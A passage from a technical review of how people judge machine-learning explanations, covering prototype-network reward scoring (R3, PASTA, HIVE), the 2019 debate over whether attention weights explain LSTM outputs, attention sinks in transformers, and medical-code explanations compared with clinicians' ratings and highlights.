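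The raters also judged one photograph at a time, so they could not penalise a prototype for matching heads in some photographs and wings in others. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that several high-reward prototypes sometimes ended up on the same body part. They warn that the reward model might give low scores to features, such as texture, that confuse people but help the network.

Later work has addressed inconsistency more directly. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) shows several patches for each prototype instead of one. Users scored 62.1% on a test with these explanations. With ProtoPNet's, they scored 51.5%, which was not significantly better than guessing. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) lets users sort a mixed prototype's patches into two groups. The method then copies the prototype and trains one copy on each group. People assessed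 the resulting prototypes in a study, a check that R3 lacks.

### PASTA: one scorer for many kinds of explanation

R3's reward model handles one kind of explanation. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024; published at AAAI 2026) introduces PASTA, a more general scorer that covers 20 explanation methods. Fourteen of them produce heatmaps, and six produce weighted lists of concepts, such as "wheel" or "pointed arch".

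The dataset contains about 21,100 explanations of how seven classifiers labelled 1,000 images. Five people answered six questions about each explanation on a five-point scale, producing 633,000 ratings. Only 24 people did all the rating, so each rated about 4,400 explanations on average. The appendix gives 147 each, which doesn't fit the total. The raters received training and attended weekly meetings to resolve confusion.

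To score a heatmap, PASTA lays it over the image and passes the result through a vision-language model, which is trained to relate images to text. A small network then predicts the rating from that model's output and the class label. For concept lists, PASTA gives the vision-language model a sentence instead. The table shows how well one of the best versions agreed with the most common of the five human ratings, measured by weighted kappa.

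| Question | Scorer | Individual rater |
|---|---|---|
| Does this match how I would explain the class? | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Can the explanation be trusted? | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Would people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| How much did it change after a slight change to the image? | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a strong change to the image? | 0.17 | 0.80 |

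The figures for individual raters are somewhat inflated, because each rater's answer helps determine the most common one. Even so, the scorer does much worse than individual raters. It is moderately good at predicting whether an explanation matches the raters' own reasons, but poor at predicting whether they find it easy to understand.

Kazmierczak and colleagues ran a demanding test of the scorer, using images and explanation methods that were not in its training data. They did not hold out any raters, so the test doesn't show how well the scorer would predict the judgements of anyone other than the 24 raters. The 2024 version of the paper includes one outside comparison, between the scorer and a model that imitates human highlights. Both ranked the same heatmap method last of three, but they ranked different methods first.

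### Ratings, scores and faithfulness

The appendix also compares the human ratings with faithfulness, measured much as in ERASER but by altering pixels instead of deleting words. For the first four questions, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.11, so faithfulness accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in ratings. The ratings were more closely related to stability. Heatmaps that changed more when the researchers added noise to the image tended to receive lower ratings, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.33.

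Kazmierczak and colleagues conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness because they have no access to what happens inside the model. This is probably right, but deletion tests are imperfect, and errors in them would also push the correlations towards zero.

They then used the scorer to steer RISE, a method that finds important regions by masking random parts of an image and recording the classifier's confidence. They weighted each mask by

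λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × classifier's confidence

At λ = 0 this is ordinary RISE, and at λ = 1 the classifier's confidence drops out entirely. The paper gives figures for two images:

| Image | λ | Predicted rating | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Home or hotel" | 0 | 4.13 | 0.098 |
| | 0.7 | 4.19 | 0.087 |
| | 1 | 4.32 | 0.033 |
| "Renaissance" | 0 | 2.82 | 0.069 |
| | 0.7 | 2.96 | 0.073 |
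| | 1 | 3.15 | 0.067 |

For the first image, the predicted rating rose by 0.19 points while faithfulness fell by two thirds. For the second, faithfulness barely changed. Two images are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but Kazmierczak and colleagues themselves warn that setting λ = 1 neglects the model's true behaviour.

They nevertheless say that PASTA can make explanations more pleasing without compromising faithfulness. Their main evidence is a different experiment that used the scorer to choose the best existing heatmap for each image. The chosen heatmaps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 across all methods. The two results are compatible because every heatmap in the second experiment came from a method that had analysed the classifier. This limits how unfaithful a pleasing heatmap can be, and the limit doesn't apply at λ = 1.

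### HIVE: what people did with the explanations

R3 and PASTA predict how people will rate an explanation, not whether it will help them. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help people, using 950 Mechanical Turk participants, 50 in each of 19 studies. It compared two heatmap methods, GradCAM and BagNet, with two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. It hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

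In the *agreement* task, each participant saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw four predictions with explanations and picked the correct one, so guessing would give 25%. These are the results for birds, with distinction figures for cases where the model's own prediction was right:

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct choice out of four |
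|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method, which Kim and colleagues attribute to confirmation bias. However, HIVE did not measure whether explanations raised belief in wrong predictions, because no group saw predictions without explanations. Kim and colleagues left that group out because, with the class names hidden, its members would have had no basis for judging the predictions. Participants believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions, which is within the margin of error of 50%. They believed its correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, the largest gap of the four methods, so its prototypes did give them some help in spotting errors.

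GradCAM did badly in the first task, with a gap of only 5 points, but did best in the second. People apparently found its explanations of wrong predictions convincing until they saw the alternatives. R3's and PASTA's raters scored explanations one at a time, as in the first task, so their ratings may miss differences that a side-by-side comparison would reveal. But even with side-by-side comparison, when GradCAM's model was wrong, people found the correct class only 26.4% of the time, which is about chance.

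Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, their ratings were almost uncorrelated with the network's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues looked for a negative rank correlation and found −0.25 in one study and −0.52 in another, neither significant. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, imply only about ten data points each, so the evidence of a gap between ratings and scores is much weaker for ProtoPNet.

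Davoodi and colleagues criticise HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, for hiding the network's activation values and for using ProtoPNet's misleading rectangles. In their own study, they asked people to choose between two prototypes and drew outlines that followed the heatmap. The objection to rectangles matters most for the similarity ratings, because participants may have been comparing the wrong areas.

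HIVE also casts doubt on overlap as a substitute for human judgement. For GradCAM, participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the heatmap overlapped the object. R3's raters looked at overlap because the rubric told them to, and people without a rubric may care about something else.

### What a scorer takes from its raters

A learned scorer reproduces the instructions and preferences behind its training data. R3's reward model learned a rubric about overlap. PASTA's scorer learned from 24 people aged 19 to 37, all based in India, and Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that it may inherit these raters' biases. They noticed that it tends to score large heatmaps higher, which matches the raters' slight dislike of sparse ones. It also learned only the most common rating for each explanation, which discards information about how much people disagreed.

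The choice of raters matters more when the subject is unfamiliar. Hoffmann and colleagues note that anyone can see a head doesn't match a stomach, but that similar mistakes would be harder to detect in medical images. A scorer trained on lay ratings of such images would learn what looks reasonable to people who can't recognize those mistakes.

Some researchers now do without human raters. *Engram Memory Network* (2026), which proposes a new kind of prototype network, says that human judgement would be ideal but is not feasible, and instead measures the similarity between prototypes and images with two existing formulas that approximate human perception. This addresses the problem HIVE found with ProtoTree, whose matches often did not look alike to people. The formulas would not reveal that a network relies on JPEG compression, because a prototype and an image can look alike even when the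 network matched them for another reason.

R3 and PASTA also respond differently to a low score. If a heatmap falls on the background, the explanation may be wrong, or the model may be at fault, as with the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting". R3 corrects the model by replacing the prototype, which changes the network's computation as well as the picture. Steering RISE with PASTA changes the heatmap but not the classifier, so if the classifier does rely on the background, the more pleasing heatmap hides the problem.

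The scorer cannot detect whether an explanation reflects what the classifier used, because its only inputs are the image, the explanation and, for PASTA, the class label. Imagine two classifiers that both label a photograph "dog", one because of the dog's face and the other because of the lawn. If both are explained with the same heatmap highlighting the face, PASTA gives both explanations the same score, although the heatmap is wrong for the second classifier. More raters or a larger scorer would not reveal the difference. Someone would have to run the classifiers, for example on the same photograph with the lawn removed.

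## Attention maps judged by readers

Attention maps are unusually easy to check against the model because attention weights are part of its computation. Researchers can shift the weights to other words and see whether the output changes. The maps also look like a ready-made explanation, since the model has already computed the numbers needed for a heatmap. By the late 2010s, papers on language processing often claimed that these maps showed how their models worked.

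### From weights to a map

Most of the models in this debate were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, and most of those were of a type called the LSTM (long short-term memory). At each position i, the network computes a hidden state hᵢ, which is its representation of that word in context. Attention then combines the states in three steps:

1. uᵢ = tanh(W hᵢ + b)
2. αᵢ = exp(uᵢ · c) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · c)
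3. h_α = Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ

Training sets the values of W, b and c. The first step transforms each state, the second scores it against c and turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the third takes the weighted average. The classifier computes its output from that average.

Suppose the words of the review "utterly terrible film" get scores of 0, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 1, so "terrible" gets a weight of 0.79 and the other two words get 0.11 each. The map shows "terrible" in a strong colour, and a reader will conclude that this word produced the output. However, the weight applies to the network's state at that position, not to the word. The networks in this debate usually process the text in both directions, so the state at "terrible" can also contain information about every other word.

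### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether words with high attention weights are responsible for the output. They used film reviews, news, tweets, hospital notes, questions about short texts and pairs of sentences. They argued that if attention is faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should produce different outputs.

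They compared the attention weights with two such measures. Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how much the output changes, like comprehensiveness for a single word. The gradient estimates how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in the word's input. Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, it averaged 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.3 between attention and leave-one-out. The two measures generally agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. In a simpler network, where each state depended on only one word, the average τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from recurrent states mixing the words.

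In their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the states fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original map emphasised "waste" and the alternative emphasised "was", but the classifier gave a 1% probability of a positive review with either map. Almost any reader would prefer the original map, although the alternative produced the same output.

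Shuffling did change the output in some cases, such as for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in their notes are enough to identify the condition. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out is ground truth, and that one output may have several valid explanations.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) mainly objected that a second map leading to the same output doesn't make the first one false, or as they put it, "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity." They also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new attention weights separately for each text, whereas a real network has to compute all its attention weights with the same trained parameters. A fair test would require finding a whole network that gives the same outputs with different attention weights.

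They trained such networks by minimising

difference in outputs − λ × difference in attention weights

where λ sets how hard the training pushes the weights apart. On film reviews, one of these networks classified as well as the original, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.906 compared with 0.902. Its weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.41 on a scale that ends at 0.69. So alternatives do exist, but they were less extreme than those that Jain and Wallace had found text by text.

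Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the networks needed attention. When they gave every word in a film review the same weight and retrained the network, its F1 score fell only from 0.902 to 0.879. The drop was under 0.01 for two news datasets, which they excluded from their later tests because weights a network hardly needs can't explain much about its outputs.

Their best evidence for attention came from training a simpler network, which processed each word without its context, and forcing it to use attention weights from elsewhere. On film reviews it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the LSTM's weights. With weights from a network trained to differ from the LSTM, it scored only 0.700. The LSTM's weights therefore do pick out words that are informative about the review, but this doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words. Human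 highlights would probably help the simpler network too.

"Attention is not Explanation" and "Attention is not not Explanation" disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter, who wrote the second paper, accept that anyone looking for the one true explanation of an LSTM's output should be wary of attention. They treat plausible explanations separately and say that people would have to judge whether attention maps provide them, but neither paper collected such judgements.

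### Rating original and shuffled maps

Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, combined human ratings with the shuffling test. The tasks were classifying film reviews and answering questions about the artificial stories in bAbI, such as where a character is. For each task, they mixed 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with shuffled weights. Annotators judged whether the three words with the highest weights were relevant to the model's prediction. They agreed closely with each other, with a kappa of 0.84 for film reviews and 0.82 for bAbI.

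| | Film reviews: original | Film reviews: shuffled | bAbI: original | bAbI: shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maps judged meaningful | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Correct outputs | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

The ratings were similar for the two tasks. People approved of most of the original maps and rejected most of the shuffled ones, so they could clearly tell learned weights from random ones. But shuffling the weights lowered the film-review model's accuracy by only 7 percentage points, compared with 74 for the bAbI model.

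Among the shuffled maps for film reviews, the output was correct for 85% of those that annotators called meaningless and 79% of the few they called meaningful. On bAbI, the corresponding figures were 19% and 43%. The output was therefore more likely to be correct on bAbI when annotators found the map meaningful, but there was no visible difference on film reviews.

The annotators correctly recognised words like "terrible" as relevant to a film review, and words about the right character as relevant to a question. But they couldn't see whether the model would have given the same output if its attention weights had been on other words. The bAbI and film-review maps equally deserved their good ratings, but only the bAbI maps showed weights that the model needed.

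### Attention as a gate

Vashishth and colleagues attribute the difference to how each model computes its weights. In the three steps above, a word's score depends only on its own state and on c, which is the same for every review. They argue that attention over a single text is therefore a gate, which controls how much of each state passes through by multiplying it by a number computed from that state. One of their examples is a review that calls a film great but adds that it is "too bad" there is no home video. The highest weights go to "great", "too" and "bad". The model gives high weight to words that suggest either verdict, and the classifier then determines the verdict from them.

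With a question, the first step becomes

uᵢ = tanh(W₁ hᵢ + W₂ q)

where q is the network's representation of the question. The weights now depend on a second text. If a story puts John in the garden and Mary in the kitchen, the weight has to move from one sentence to the other when the question changes from John to Mary.

In the simpler of the two designs tested, the question affects the output only through the attention weights, because the classifier receives only the weighted average of the story's states. Shuffling the weights or making them equal therefore removes the question's influence. The results on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, fit this very well. With equal weights throughout training, accuracy fell from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the accuracy of guessing among three answers. On film reviews, the same change lowered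 accuracy by 0.8 points.

The large drop on bAbI is good evidence that the model depends on its attention weights, but weaker evidence that the top three words are the reason for the answer, because any change that kept the model from using the question would cause the same drop.

The gate argument also does not establish Vashishth and colleagues' conclusion that weights over a single text do not reflect the reasoning behind the output. A gate can be a good explanation. If it shuts out every word except "terrible", and the state at "terrible" contains only that word, the output must come from "terrible". Something else has to explain why the film-review model still works when the gate lets through the wrong words.

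### When swapping the weights changes little

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* that the hidden states are too similar to one another. Averaging nearly identical states gives about the same result whatever the weights.

If two hidden states of length 1 point 20° apart, at (1, 0) and (0.94, 0.34), and have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, their weighted average is (0.99, 0.03). Swapping the weights moves the average to (0.95, 0.31). If the states are 90° apart, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same swap moves the average from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), about four times as far.

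Suppose a classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, multiplies the result by 4 and converts it into a probability with the logistic function. Swapping the weights changes the probability of "positive" from 98% to 93% at 20°, and from 96% to 4% at 90°. The swap reverses the heatmap in both cases, but it has a large effect on the output only at 90°.

To measure how similar a set of m states is, Mohankumar and colleagues use conicity, the average cosine of the angle between each state and the mean of all the states:

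conicity = (1/m) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄), where h̄ = (1/m) Σⱼ hⱼ

A conicity of 1 means that all the states point the same way. The pair at 20° has a conicity of 0.98 and the pair at 90° has 0.71. The second value is high only because there are two states. For m perpendicular states of equal length, conicity is 1/√m, or 0.1 for a text of 100 words. Mohankumar and colleagues measured conicities between 0.43 and 0.77 in ordinary LSTMs, depending on the dataset, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for random directions.

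High conicity can't be the whole explanation, because a classifier can magnify small differences between states. The LSTMs' conicity did not differ hugely between tasks, at 0.69 on film reviews and 0.56 on both SNLI and the simplest bAbI task. Yet when Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights of similar networks, accuracy fell by about 5 points on film reviews, 41 on SNLI and 68 on bAbI. This is probably because, where the question can affect the output only through the weights, training has to make the classifier sensitive to them, even if the states are fairly similar. The gate and the similar states therefore probably both contribute.

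### Training the states to differ

Mohankumar and colleagues then trained LSTMs whose states were less alike. They added conicity to the training loss:

loss = −log p(correct answer) + λ × conicity

The first term rewards correct answers, and the second penalises similar states. λ was 0.5 for most datasets. Conicity fell by at least 70% on every dataset, usually with little loss of accuracy. On Yelp restaurant and business reviews, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.4%. The largest drop was from 63.1% to 58.2%, on a dataset of questions about CNN news articles.

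By several tests, attention became more faithful. Shuffling the weights now changed the outputs much more. Erasing states in order of attention, starting with the highest, usually changed the output after fewer erasures. The weights also agreed better with gradients on every dataset except SNLI.

The new maps also put less attention on punctuation. On Yelp, punctuation made up 11.0% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention. With diverse states, that share fell to 3.1%. It fell from 34.0% to 13.8% on Amazon reviews and from 23.0% to 3.4% on pairs of Quora questions. In the reviews, more of the attention went to adjectives.

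A heatmap that highlights punctuation could mean that the classifier relies on punctuation, as the invented film-review classifier does. Mohankumar and colleagues think it more likely that the state at a full stop summarised the text around it. If so, the old map correctly showed which states the network used, but it misled readers about the words, because they can't tell from a coloured full stop that the state behind it contains the word "terrible". Making the states differ makes each one more likely to represent its own word, so a map drawn over the words means roughly what readers think it means.

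Fifteen computer science graduates from the researchers' own institutions then compared the maps for 200 texts from each of four datasets. Three annotators judged each text, and the majority vote decided the result. Annotators saw the text and both models' maps and predictions, and chose the map that better explained the prediction. They could skip a text if they could not decide.

| Dataset | Conicity, before → after | Correlation with gradients, before → after | Preferred the new map |
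|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.53 → 0.06 | 0.55 → 0.79 | 72.3% |
| SNLI | 0.56 → 0.12 | 0.58 → 0.51 | 62.2% |
| Quora questions | 0.59 → 0.04 | 0.19 → 0.58 | 88.4% |
| bAbI (simplest task) | 0.56 → 0.07 | 0.56 → 0.91 | 99.0% |

The annotators also chose which map covered all the necessary words and which avoided unnecessary ones. They favored the new maps on both criteria in all four datasets. On Yelp, their preference was much stronger on avoiding unnecessary words (89.5%) than on covering necessary ones (64.9%), as one would expect if the main improvement was removing weight from punctuation.

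Mohankumar and colleagues changed the representation to make attention more faithful, and people then preferred the result. Unlike R3 and PASTA, their method did not use human ratings to change or choose the explanations, so the preferences are much better evidence than a score that the method was trained to improve. The preference was also weakest on SNLI, the one dataset where agreement with gradients fell, although four datasets are too few to establish a pattern.

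Still, people preferred the faithful maps because these models seem to have relied on sensible words. If a classifier had relied on full stops, the annotators would probably have preferred the less faithful map. People also don't reliably notice when a map is misleading. Pruthi and others found that people trusted attention maps almost as much as usual when the maps hid what the model used.

### What carries over to present-day transformers

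Current language models are transformers, not recurrent networks, and they use attention differently. Each position has a query, a key and a value, all computed from its state. As Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, set out, the standard formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where d is the length of a key. Each position's query is compared with the keys of the other positions to produce the weights, which then average the values. Many heads do this in parallel, in layer after layer, so a single output comes with hundreds of maps. States also pass from one layer to the next by connections that skip attention. According to one study covered in the survey by Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022), *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, these connections carry most of the information in BERT, an early transformer.

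The gate argument doesn't apply to transformers in its original form, because their attention weights depend on pairs of positions even when there is only one text. When Vashishth and colleagues shuffled BERT's attention weights, performance on single texts dropped substantially. So the finding that shuffling hardly matters for text classification is specific to recurrent networks. But this sensitivity doesn't make a transformer's attention maps good explanations, since scrambling almost any essential part of a network would harm its performance.

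Transformers show a pattern similar to the weight on punctuation. In the ordinary model that Qiu and colleagues examined, an average of 46.7% of the attention went to the first token of the text, whatever it was, and 83% in one layer. When they added a separate gate after attention, which can shrink a head's contribution towards zero, the first token's share fell to 4.8%. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) concludes that the weight piles up because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when the head has nothing useful to add, so the surplus goes to a token where it does little harm. The same paper notes that the evidence covers texts of up to 128,000 tokens and a model of 15 billion parameters, both smaller than what companies now deploy.

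A designer could hide the first token and rescale the other weights to get a more attractive map, but then a head that contributes almost nothing would look as decisive as any other. A proof in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) shows the same problem in models that have a learned outlet for surplus attention. Their weights equal ordinary attention weights multiplied by a gate between 0 and 1:

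new weight = ordinary weight × gate

Within a head, all words share the same gate, so their ranking doesn't change. If "terrible" has an ordinary weight of 0.79, its new weight is 0.71 with a gate of 0.9 and 0.04 with a gate of 0.05. A heatmap that scales its colours to the largest weight would look identical in both cases.

Evidence from transformers also supports the idea that a punctuation mark matters because of what its state contains. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) tested four small language models of up to 3.2 billion parameters. Inserting commas at clause boundaries improved the models' predictions of later words, but raising the attention on punctuation, articles and prepositions by 16% to 24% produced no overall improvement in any model. They conclude that these tokens contribute through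 what their states compute rather than through how much attention they get. The test isn't conclusive, because they verified the extra attention only over short distances, while many of the null results concern longer ones.

Maps can also look informative while failing to distinguish success from failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a model that had been told not to use a certain word. The share of attention on "Do not" was 0.6% whether or not the model obeyed, and the share on the forbidden word was also almost the same in both cases. A reader shown a map from a failure could easily conclude that the forbidden word drew too much attention, but maps from the successes would fit that explanation equally well. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) gives a similar warning, citing earlier findings that attention maps can show linguistically plausible patterns even when the underlying computation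 has nothing to do with relations between words.

Attention weights in transformers contain usable information, but extracting it takes some work. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) define a passage as influential if removing it makes the model's response less probable. The usual shortcut, averaging the weights over all heads, predicts influence well for some models and badly for others, such as Phi-3.5-mini. Readers are still often shown these averages. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) showed five medical experts maps averaged over heads. The experts gave low ratings, which varied with how the interface highlighted the words.

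Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead learn a coefficient for each head:

score of a passage = Σ over heads (coefficient × attention on the passage)

To set the coefficients, the researchers removed random parts of each of 2,000 texts 32 times and recorded how the probability of the response changed. Once they had a model's coefficients, they could score new texts without removing anything. The scores predicted the effects of removal, including on Phi-3.5-mini, about as well as methods that run many removals for every text.

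In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a player's shortest field goal in an American football game report. The head with the highest coefficient put its weight on words that seem clearly relevant to the answer, while the head with the coefficient closest to zero put it on apparently unrelated parts of the report. As with the diverse LSTMs, the more plausible map came from a procedure that did not use readers' opinions. This example is not a rating study, and a reader might well have chosen the same head, but the evidence that this choice was right for the model comes from the removals.

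## Attention judged by doctors and matched to human highlights

Most people who judged the attention maps in these studies were reading everyday texts such as restaurant reviews, but hospital notes require more expertise. After a patient's stay, staff assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which hospitals use for billing and researchers use to study patients' health. ICD-9, an older version, has over 15,000 codes, and a typical discharge summary has well over a thousand words. A program that suggests codes and highlights the relevant passages could save staff a lot of reading.

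### One physician and one hundred codes

Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, introduced such a program, CAML, and asked a physician to judge its explanations. CAML represents each position in a note by a state computed from a short window of words. It then computes a separate attention map for each code ℓ:

α_ℓ = softmax(Hᵀ u_ℓ)

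H holds the states of all positions, and training sets a separate vector u_ℓ for each code. The attention maps for pneumonia and heart failure can therefore highlight different paragraphs of the same note.

The physician judged snippets for 100 predicted codes. For each code, four methods each supplied one snippet, made up of the four words the method ranked highest and five more on either side. CAML used its attention weights. A plain convolutional network and a logistic regression used the words that contributed most to their own predictions. The fourth method picked the words most similar to the code's official description and used no trained classifier. Without knowing which method produced each snippet, the physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the presence of the code, and could mark the best as "highly informative".

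| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML | 46 | 22 |
| Matching the code description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Plain convolutional network | 36 | 13 |

Mullenbach and colleagues conclude that attention identifies meaningful explanations. But picking snippets by matching their words to the description did about as well as attention, though word matching had a small advantage because the study left out cases where no words matched. Each count has a margin of error of up to ten points. Only one doctor judged the snippets, so we can't tell whether another would have chosen the same ones.

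The physician judged how informative each passage was about the code, not whether CAML had relied on it. For "Systolic heart failure, unspecified", description matching selected a sentence saying that the "pulmonary artery systolic pressure is normal", which the physician rejected. Logistic regression selected a mention of "systolic dysfunction", which the physician marked as highly informative. Both judgements are sensible, but they depend on what the passages say about the patient's heart and would have been the same whatever the classifiers had relied on.

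### Predicting the physician's verdict

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, tried to produce explanations that were both faithful and plausible for DR-CAML, a variant of CAML. They fitted 8,922 linear models, one per code, to predict DR-CAML's outputs from the words in a note. These models act as a surrogate, as in LIME, but cover the whole dataset instead of one input.

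They measured faithfulness by how closely the surrogate reproduced DR-CAML's outputs on new notes. The correlation was 0.79, compared with −0.20 for a logistic regression trained on the true codes. The surrogate therefore imitates DR-CAML fairly well, but two models can agree on outputs for different reasons. For example, a surrogate that relied on the word "terrible" would imitate the punctuation classifier very well on ordinary film reviews.

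To evaluate plausibility, they wanted to reuse the physician's 2018 judgements, but the surviving records did not show which method had produced which snippet. Their best reconstruction gave CAML 54 informative snippets and description matching 48, which reverses the published order. They then trained a classifier to predict whether the physician would have approved a new snippet. It was right for 67.2% of held-out snippets, or 60.6% when they held out all the snippets for a code together. Since the physician had approved about 42% of snippets, a classifier that rejected everything would have been right 58% of the time.

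This classifier classified 65 of the surrogate's 99 snippets as plausible, and 48 of DR-CAML's. When Wood-Doughty and colleagues allowed for the classifier's uncertainty, the ranges were 39 to 59 for the surrogate and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML, so they claim only that the surrogate is at least as plausible as DR-CAML. They also say the method needs new human ratings.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Current Explainability Help Provide References in Clinical Notes*, collected ratings on a much larger scale. They explained a newer transformer-based coding model with its attention weights and, separately, with linear surrogates similar to those of Wood-Doughty and colleagues. Six professional coders and two people without coding experience rated snippets for 3,813 predictions. The table gives the share they rated informative or highly informative.

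| Source of the snippet | Lay annotators | Professional coders |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| Linear surrogates | 57.3% | 9.4% |

The professionals rejected nine in ten snippets from the surrogates, the kind of explanation that the imitation physician had rated highest. This is a good reason to distrust the predicted verdicts, though it doesn't directly refute them, because the two studies tested explanations of different models.

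The lay annotators were more lenient than the professionals, and the two groups also disagreed about which attention snippets were highly informative. Of the snippets that at least one group called highly informative, only 39% were chosen by both. If the professionals had only been stricter, their choices would have been a subset of the lay group's, and the figure would have been 78%.

### Scoring a map against highlights

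Researchers must collect new ratings for every new explanation method. Human highlights take less work in the long run, because annotators mark each text once and researchers can then score any number of maps against those marks.

A common score is average precision, which Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, define as a weighted mean:

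AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Here the words are in order of weight. Pₙ is the precision, or the share of the top n words that people highlighted, and Rₙ is the recall, or the share of all highlighted words that appear in the top n. Suppose an annotator highlights "plot" and "terrible" in "The plot was utterly terrible", and a model's attention is as follows:

| Rank | Word | Weight | Highlighted | Precision | Recall |
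|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | terrible | 0.40 | yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | utterly | 0.25 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | plot | 0.20 | yes | 2/3 | 1 |
| 4 | was | 0.10 | no | 2/4 | 1 |
| 5 | the | 0.05 | no | 2/5 | 1 |

Recall rises only at ranks 1 and 3, by a half each time, so the average precision is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2/3 = 0.83. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random order would score 0.59 on average for this sentence and the worst possible order would score 0.33. The score also depends only on the order of the weights, not their size, so it would still be 0.83 if "terrible" had a weight of 0.96 and the other words shared the rest.

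Zaman and Belinkov averaged this score over e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which annotators highlighted the words that show whether one sentence implies the other. Two gradient-based methods scored 0.655 and 0.653. Zaman and Belinkov also tested faithfulness by checking whether each method gave matching scores to matching words when a multilingual model read the same sentences in translation. The same two methods scored 0.57 and 0.72 on that test. The translation test showed a difference between the methods that agreement with highlights did not, but it is also imperfect, because a method that always highlighted nouns would score well.

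### Attention compared with a simple heuristic

Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025) also used e-SNLI in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, to assess attention in an LSTM that compares two sentences. They added a heuristic that scores each word by the sum of its similarities to the content words of the other sentence, so "bicycles" gets a high score if the other sentence mentions "bikes". Like description matching in the clinical study, this heuristic uses no classifier.

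The heuristic's scores correlated with the human highlights at 0.52. To compare all three, the researchers applied a cut-off to the heuristic and measured how well the highlights and the attention weights identified the words that scored above it, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. At a cut-off of 0.7, the highlights scored 0.65 and the attention weights 0.56. The highlights did better at 85% of the cut-offs. Much of the attention fell on articles and punctuation, perhaps because the states at those positions summarise other words, as Mohankumar and colleagues suspected of their own LSTMs.

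Results in clinical coding depend heavily on how researchers count a match. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), medical professionals highlighted the evidence for each code in 150 discharge summaries. The 200 tokens with the most attention matched these highlights poorly, with F1 scores of 3% to 5% for three coding models. Passages chosen by Gemini 2 Flash, a general-purpose language model, scored 30%. Part of the gap comes from the 200-token cut-off, because the professionals marked only about 13 tokens per code. A list of 200 would be mostly wrong even if it contained all 13.

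Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, used a different dataset and multiplied attention by a gradient-based score. Their best model's explanations shared at least one token with the professional coders' evidence in about 80% of cases. Requiring only one shared token is a much more generous criterion, but they argue that such an overlap is often enough to direct a coder to the right part of the note.

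### Training attention on highlights

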